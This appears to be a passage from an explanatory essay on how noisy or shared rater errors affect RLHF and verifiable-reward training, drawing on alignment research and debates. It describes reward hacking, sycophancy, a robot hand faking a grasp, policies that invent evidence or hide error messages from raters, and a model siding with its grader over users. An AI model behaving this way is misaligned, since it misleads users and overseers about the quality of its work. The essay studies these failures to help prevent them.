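Some experiments in mathematics seem to show far greater tolerance of noise. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, so developers can reward the policy without a reward model. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen-2.5-7B on about 57,000 problems. With correct rewards, its accuracy on a standard test rose from 5% to a peak of 75.9%. It still reached 72.0% when the researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of problems, giving a point for wrong answers and nothing for right ones, but training collapsed when they reversed 50%.

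As with flipped labels, randomly flipping fewer than half of the rewards weakens the push towards right answers without reversing it. A real checker may make more mistakes on right answers than on wrong ones, or the other way round, but the push is still towards right answers as long as they earn more on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues) analyses when such noise only slows learning and when it reverses it.

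Some models tolerated even more errors. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to some of 2,048 training problems with the model's most common wrong answer to each. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. This is possible because the replacements reward wrong answers that have little in common across problems, while the remaining correct answers all reward sound reasoning.

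Llama models got worse once half the answers were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining text. In mathematics, Llama learned the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones, which suggests it was memorising them. Rahman and colleagues then trained a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked examples of reasoning. After that, it improved even with 70% of the answers replaced.

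A model that already has the ability a task requires may need little information from the reward. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random rewards improved both Qwen and Llama models on some tasks that suited them, but did not meaningfully improve Llama's mathematics. These gains can't come from information in the rewards, so they are poor evidence that a model can learn something new from noisy rewards. Some researchers doubt the claims that training tolerates this noise. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) disputes earlier reports that training on entirely incorrect answers lowers performance by only about 5%.

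### Why the results differ

Random reward errors differ from a reward model's errors mainly in whether the policy can learn to exploit them. If a checker flips its rewards at random, it rewards wrong answers on some problems but not on others, so no general habit of making mistakes raises the average reward. A reward model's errors depend on the text of the answer. If it overrates a phrase, it will keep doing so, and the policy can learn to use that phrase everywhere.

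Lv and colleagues tested both kinds of error on the same model. In one experiment, they rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "let me check", regardless of whether the answer was correct. Accuracy reached 70.2%, nearly as high as with correct rewards, and then fell. The model had learned to keep reconsidering its work until it ran out of space, sometimes after finding the right answer. A penalty for repetition didn't stop this, because the model used different words each time.

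Other rewards that depend on the text have failed in similar ways. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), a reward model scored each step of a solution, and the policy learned to add needless steps that scored well without making its answers more accurate. Rahman and colleagues rewarded models for answers that matched the majority of their own attempts. One Qwen model improved at first but collapsed after 500 training steps, as it converged on a single output that always matched the majority.

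Noisy human labels fall between these cases. The flips may be random, but they happen before the reward model is trained. Any noise that doesn't average out becomes a fixed error in the reward model's scores, which then affects the policy repeatedly during training. The same rate of random flips should therefore do more harm in preference labels than in rewards drawn fresh during training, unless there are enough comparisons to average them out.

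Lv and colleagues also trained policies with reward models of different accuracy, using HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences on open-ended questions. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model beat the one trained with a 75%-accurate model by only 4 percentage points, which means little on 200 test questions, but it beat the one trained with a 65%-accurate model by 25 points. Reward model accuracy could therefore fall to 75% here without much harm, but not to 65%. The runs lasted only 200 steps, so the 75%-accurate model might have done worse with longer training.

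### A good teacher has to separate the answers

The 65%-accurate reward model's scores also varied less than those of the most accurate model, with a variance of 0.07 compared with 0.19, so they gave the policy a weaker signal for favouring one answer over another. Lv and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of low accuracy from those of low variance.

Low variance is what makes even a perfectly accurate reward model a slow teacher in the work of Razin and colleagues. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

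1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance 100-fold without adding any information, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

The variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives rambling answers 0 and clear answers 1. A policy that rambles half the time can learn from these rewards, but one that always writes clearly gets 1 every time and so learns nothing from them. It would learn more from a reward model that scores clear answers by their accuracy. Razin and colleagues prove for a simplified kind of policy that the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. In some of their experiments, a reward model with higher variance trained a policy better than the true reward did.

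Randomly flipping preference labels shrinks the gaps between reward scores, but rescaling can largely restore them. Rescaling can't restore a distinction that raters never made, so the evidence on random flips may not apply to that kind of error.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

As training continues, the policy writes more of the answers that the reward model scores highest, so the reward model's mistakes about those answers matter more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect for an idealised policy in *Chasing the Tail*. They measure an answer's quality, u, by its rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The trained policy then writes answers of quality u in proportion to e^(u/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

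We can use their formula to compare two faulty reward models. One reverses the order of the best tenth of answers, and the other reverses the order of the worst half. Both rank the remaining answers correctly.

| Reward model | Accuracy on random pairs | Win rate at 1.3 nats | Win rate at 2.9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Best tenth reversed | 99% | 89% | 92% |
| Bottom half reversed | 75% | 90% | 98% |

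The win rates are against the starting policy. The reward model with 99% accuracy produces the worse policy, because its few errors are all on answers the policy ends up writing. The difference is hard to see early in training.

A perfect reversal is an extreme case, but ordinary noise also has the most effect on how the best answers are ranked, because they are close in quality. In the first example, where quality and error varied equally, the reward model ranked 75% of random pairs correctly, but it would choose correctly between the best and second-best of 100 answers only about 60% of the time.

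Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to make the reward more accurate for the best answers by using rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared answers from other models and added criteria that distinguished them. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention urgent imaging. Another model checked the policy's answers against the rubric.

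| Rubrics for health questions | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40% | 66% | 22% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 42% | 68% | 22% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 46% | 67% | 27% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 49% | 69% | 31% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent, varied answers | 48% | 70% | 34% |

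The policy started as a base model, and its opponent was a stronger version of the same model. Refining the rubrics with excellent answers made them more accurate, mainly at comparing two strong answers, and the policy improved too. Accuracy on those comparisons still stayed below 50%, partly because ties counted as errors. Policies trained with the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer. GPT-4.1 also judged each policy's answers against the opponent's, so the win rates partly measure how well each policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences, but scores on a separate health benchmark rose too.

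Policies can still over-optimise when the reward comes from a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90% of the weight in the rubrics it studied went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid. After training, policies met 42.5% of the criteria for what to contain, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the criteria for what to avoid than before. Their answers also became longer and contained more false claims, although the study doesn't establish that the rubrics' imbalance caused this.

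### How far coarse judgements can go

Suppose raters can tell only whether an answer belongs to the best tenth of what the starting policy writes. A policy that learned to write only such answers would beat the starting policy 95% of the time, at a cost of log 10, or 2.3 nats. More generally, if raters can recognise the best share s of answers, the policy can reach a win rate of

1 − s/2

for log(1/s) nats. Even raters who only recognise the better half can take it to 75%. Random mistakes don't change these limits, as long as there are enough labels to average them out.

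Coarse judgements can therefore provide most of the improvement needed to turn a model that often rambles or ignores the question into a useful assistant. But once every answer passes the raters' test, their judgements no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones. If training continues, the policy can raise its score only by exploiting the reward model's errors. The remaining 5% may also be more important than its size suggests. On a hard medical question, perhaps only one answer in 1,000 has the right diagnosis, so a policy that has only learned to give answers from the best tenth will usually miss it.

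Developers can improve the policy further by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. If raters could pick out the best tenth in each of three rounds, the policy would reach the best thousandth of its original answers. But each round is harder to judge than the last because the obviously bad answers are gone. In his latest batch of comparisons, Lambert had to choose between coherent answers mostly on style, which suggests that raters already find the later rounds difficult for many ordinary requests.

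## Errors that raters share and more data cannot remove

Suppose the user who asks about onions adds that he has always blamed the smell. Answer A corrects him and explains that a gas causes the tears, while answer B compliments his instinct and agrees. A is truly better by 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but raters add 0.8 to B's score because they like flattery. B therefore looks better to them by 0.4 and wins σ(0.4), or about 60%, of the comparisons.

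More comparisons only make the wrong ranking more certain. Out of 100 votes, B gets about 60, give or take 5, so A still has about a 2% chance of winning the majority. Out of 10,000 votes, B gets about 5,990, give or take 49, and A has no realistic chance. If n is the number of comparisons and p is the share that B wins, the typical error in the estimated gap is given by

error² = (shared error)² + 1 / (n × p × (1 − p))

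Only the last term shrinks as n grows. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 lowers the typical error from 0.83 to 0.80.

The usual methods for reducing random error don't help either. If five people judge each pair and the majority decides, the worse response, B, wins 68% of the time instead of 60%. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, B's share falls to 55%, so removing those flips would strengthen the wrong preference. Dropping labels that other reward models disagree with may remove correct labels if those models learned from raters with the same taste.

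A shared error doesn't always change which answer wins most comparisons, though. If A were better by 1.5, it would still win 67% of them despite the flattery. A policy can also be both correct and flattering, and the reward model would score that highest. Correctness and flattery conflict mainly when the user is wrong, which is also when he most needs the correct answer.

### Larger image models and wrong labels

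In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found some evidence that more capable models are more likely to repeat raters' errors. They used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then had five online workers check each flagged example, or each of a sample in the two largest sets. In ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the workers confirmed errors in about 6% of the 50,000 test images. For 1,428 images, most of the workers agreed on a different label.

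The researchers then compared 34 image models on those images. NASNet, a large network, matched the original wrong labels most often but ranked 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The models hadn't trained on these images, so they can't have memorised the wrong labels. A likely explanation is that people make the same mistakes throughout ImageNet, and the larger models had learned to predict them.

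The reversal may be less dramatic than it looks. Northcutt and colleagues flagged the images using ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, and counted a label as corrected when the workers preferred the software's suggestion. This probably favours both ResNets. The researchers also leave the cause open, since developers may have tuned the newer models to do well on the flawed test. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the full test, where the larger models still did best. Wrong labels would have to make up about 9% of the test, instead of 2.9%, before ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50.

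### Davis, Wentworth and Yudkowsky's point 20

Zack M. Davis raised the question of shared errors in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia cites digit experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, in which networks learned well from mostly wrong labels. She asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance "rather than ... death", and Doomimir never answers her.

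In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave what he considers the standard answer, point 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that people who rate AI systems make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore includes the errors, and a model that learns the ratings perfectly will give high scores to whatever causes people to make those errors.

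Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the digit networks also performed well when the wrong labels favoured particular digits. Wentworth replied that this held only while the correct digit was the most common label. He expected accuracy to approach zero once a wrong digit became more common.

The flattery example supports Wentworth, because most raters choose the wrong answer. But Turner's point still matters, because a minority of raters who make a predictable mistake will usually be outvoted. The harm from shared error therefore depends on how often most raters are wrong, and about what, which we can't learn from the digit experiments.

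Wentworth and Turner also disagreed about Burns and colleagues' experiments, in which a strong model learned from a weaker one's labels. Wentworth estimated from the published charts that the weak model was right about 60% of the time. The strong model rejected about 10% of the weak model's correct labels and repeated about 70% of its mistakes, so it was wrong on about 34% of the questions (6% + 28%). Wentworth attributed the 28 points to the strong model copying the weak one's mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that some questions are hard for both models, so the strong model might have missed many of them even with correct labels. Turner stressed that larger strong models copied less.

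That commenter thought another result from the same paper was a better reason for concern. The strong model copied many more of the weak model's mistakes when they were easy to predict, and a preference for flattery is a very predictable mistake.

Wentworth had already discussed point 20 with Eli Tyre in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre asked why a reward model that was slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth answered that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but human ratings are sometimes nowhere near what people want. One of his milder examples is a theme park, where queues might take up 95% of the day but only 30% of a visitor's memories. Nearly all visitors who rated their day afterwards would give the queues too little weight, and collecting a million more ratings wouldn't correct the error.

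Tyre wondered whether a trillion varied examples of happiness might still define the concept well enough. Wentworth agreed that a model could learn the concept, even without labels, but he doubted that training on ratings would make the model pursue happiness instead of high ratings.

### Predicting the rater or judging like one

Davis replied to Wentworth's comment with a distinction that Paul Christiano drew in *Two Kinds of Generalization* in 2015. Two systems that label videos can illustrate it. One predicts what label a person would give, while the other has concepts like a person's and uses them to work out what the video shows. Both will label a video of an apple correctly. But if a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple, the system that predicts people's labels may answer "apple", because some people would take the money.

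When raters' preferences differ from the truth, a reward model's training loss favours predicting the raters. In the flattery example, the average loss is 0.67 for a reward model that predicts the raters and 0.75 for one that gives the answers their true scores. Over 100 such comparisons, this difference gives odds of about 2,700 to 1 in favour of the model that predicts the raters, enough to overcome a strong initial tendency to prefer the truth. But if such comparisons are rare, they barely affect the total loss, and training may end before the reward model learns the raters' weakness for flattery. This fits Davis's view that the outcome depends on practical details such as when training stops.

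Wentworth, writing in Doomimir's voice, answered that models already exploit raters and gave the example of a simulated robot hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a policy that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put the hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to a rater watching the video. The camera angle caused the rater's mistake, so a thousand more raters watching the same video would probably have made it too.

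Davis, now writing as Simplicia, thought language models were different. The robot had learned everything from reinforcement learning, while a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and RLHF with a KL penalty changes it only a little. A model that began to threaten or bribe its raters would have changed much more than that.

Wentworth replied that pretraining probably makes raters easier to exploit, because a model trained on internet text has learned a lot about human mistakes. He expected subtle problems, such as popular falsehoods that raters believe and detailed citations that nobody has time to check. He thought threats and bribes were the wrong thing to look for, since they seldom work.

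As a rough calculation, suppose the starting policy threatens the rater in one answer in a billion. Making threats nearly certain would take a KL divergence of about 21 nats, far more than the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in one experiment. Suppose also that, when a user is wrong, the starting policy gives the flattering answer 10% of the time and the correct one 90%. The raters' 60–40 preference for flattery corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4, so with a KL penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.4/β). At β = 0.2 the policy flatters 45% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it flatters 86% of the time, with a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats. A KL budget therefore rules out behaviour that was extremely rare to begin with, but it has much less effect on ordinary flattery, and training can turn the raters' mild preference into a much stronger habit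 in the policy.

Davis expected some sycophancy, but found it much less frightening than a model that threatens people. He cited Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, where people liked the summaries best after a moderate amount of training, as proof that researchers can study such failures and fix them. Wentworth noted that people had also judged those summaries, so the experiment couldn't reveal mistakes that the judges shared with the raters. The same objection applies to many of the win rates reported for RLHF, whether the judges are people or language models. To detect shared errors, we need tests with answers more reliable than the training labels.

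### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

Questions with known answers are one way to test for errors that raters share. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants often told users what they seemed to want to hear. In human preference data, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and training against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

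Raters weren't the only cause of sycophancy, since the model whose training Sharma, Tong and colleagues followed was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had already found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion, and that RLHF didn't remove this tendency. This makes sense if pretraining teaches a model that people tend to talk to others who agree with them. Sycophancy would then be common enough at the start that RLHF could increase it with little KL divergence from the starting model.

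OpenAI had this problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

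ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI can hardly have been short of ratings. But it had no test specifically for sycophancy, and its usual tests didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

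OpenAI's sycophancy problem is good evidence that plentiful feedback can make a shared bias worse, but it concerns users more than paid raters. Users rate answers to their own questions and may enjoy the compliments, while a paid rater reads compliments addressed to somebody else. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its main reward signal, which had limited the flattery, was presumably also based partly on human preferences.

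### Hurried raters and missing stories

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave paid raters between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether the results were correct. After RLHF, the models convinced raters more often but weren't correct more often. The rate at which raters approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs.

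In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on what caused this. They found that the original paper's code cut the stories so short that the policy couldn't have worked out the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. In their rerun, the policy chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers and invented evidence to support it.

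They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result.

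Chandna and colleagues tested only the story task, with one of its two reward models, and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They also found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model's limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had other help that the reward model lacked.

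Both sides' results fit a fairly simple explanation. A judge who hasn't seen the story can reward only how convincing an argument sounds, so training produces convincing arguments. If the judge can check the argument against the story, the same kind of training can produce correct answers. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but the two sets of results together are good evidence that it matters when judges all lack the same information. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

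### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this incentive mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Scott Emmons, one of the authors, discusses the paper in an interview (Filan, 2024, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*). In the paper's model, raters care about what happened but see only part of it, such as a video from one camera or a log of an AI agent's work. They form a belief about the rest from what they see and rate accordingly. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns exactly how good each outcome looks to the raters, which may differ from how good it is.

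Suppose an agent installs software, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. A careful policy succeeds 80% of the time and leaves any error messages in the log. Another policy hides all error messages and succeeds 70% of the time. When raters see a log without errors, they believe there is a 90% chance the installation worked, so they value it at 0.9. They value a log with errors at 0.

| Policy | True average value | Average rating | Overestimation | Underestimation |
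|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors in the log | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Hides errors | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The policy that hides errors gets the better rating although it does worse work. Its failures make up 30% of its attempts, and the raters value each of them 0.9 too highly, which gives the overestimation of 0.27. For any policy,

average rating − true value = overestimation − underestimation

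Suppose the truly best policy doesn't have the best ratings, and training replaces it with the one that does. The rating goes up and the true value goes down, so the rating minus the true value must increase. Raters must therefore overestimate the new policy's work more than the old one's, underestimate it less, or both. Lang, Foote and colleagues call the harmful form of greater overestimation "deceptive inflation", though it doesn't require any intention to deceive.

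It is often harmless for raters to underestimate a policy's work less, but the policy can waste effort on making its good work visible. For example, a child might vacuum only the rooms where the parents happen to be. The house gets no cleaner than it otherwise would, and the noise bothers the parents.

These results are theorems about ideal training, so they don't establish how common such policies are in practice. They do show that RLHF can go wrong even when raters are careful and unbiased. The raters in the example are honest and make no slips, but they misjudge the agent because they don't know it may be hiding errors. If they knew, they could give less weight to a clean log. The researchers suggest including a model of raters' beliefs in reward learning, but someone would first have to find out what those beliefs are.

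### Siding with the grader

A policy may learn specific habits that raters happen to reward, such as flattery, or it may learn to predict what its grader will reward and produce that. The second would be harder to correct, because the policy could exploit weaknesses in a grader even if they never came up in training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They took versions from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

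This is more direct evidence for Yudkowsky's concern than the digit experiments, because the researchers separated what the grader rewards from what people want. But it isn't evidence about human comparisons in particular. A run without safety training also differs from how companies prepare a model for release, so we can't conclude that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect.

### What can reduce a shared error

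More votes of the same kind won't remove errors that raters share, so developers have to change what the raters know, what they judge, or who judges.

Giving raters the missing information is the simplest approach, and it has the clearest results. OpenAI added thick lines to the robot hand video so that raters could judge depth. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, giving the full story to the policy and the reward model raised accuracy from about chance to over 70%. But somebody has to notice what is missing. Wentworth also points out that experts share false beliefs of their own, and that raters can't wait years to see whether advice turns out well.

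AI models can help raters find problems they would otherwise miss. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who helped develop RLHF, argues that it is much easier to confirm a bug that a model has pointed out than to find it yourself. OpenAI tested the idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). In code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred a model's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and found about as many real bugs.

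Software that suggests labels can also mislead all the raters in the same way. Northcutt and colleagues showed online workers the software's suggested label next to the original, and the workers chose the suggestion for 24.7% of a sample of flagged images. Experts who looked at the same images chose it for only 17.7% and more often rejected both labels. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 for the workers. Both groups found about the same share of wrong labels (42% and 41%), so the workers noticed errors nearly as well as the experts but were worse at choosing the correct label.

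Developers can use written criteria to tell raters to ignore a cue they would otherwise reward. In the onion example, a criterion might be whether the answer corrects the user's mistake, which B would fail however pleasant it was. There is some evidence that this helps, since Jagadeesh and colleagues saw broad improvements with detailed criteria and none with a general reward for helpfulness. However, the people who write the criteria may share a bias too. Davis has Simplicia complain that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly with AI ratings based on written principles, sounds preachy and condescending. A written rule also does little if nobody tests whether the model follows it. OpenAI had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models when it released the GPT-4o update.

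For some tasks, such as mathematics and coding, a program can replace the rater's opinion, and flattery does not affect its result. Such rewards worked well in Lv and colleagues' mathematics experiments, even when many of them were wrong. But a program checks only what its author thought to check. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' programming task, the reward depended on the two easiest tests for each problem, so incorrect code could pass both.

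Most requests have no objective check. In remarks quoted by Willison (2024), Karpathy asks how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article. Developers can check some parts of a summary, such as whether its figures appear in the article, but people still have to decide whether it kept the important points.
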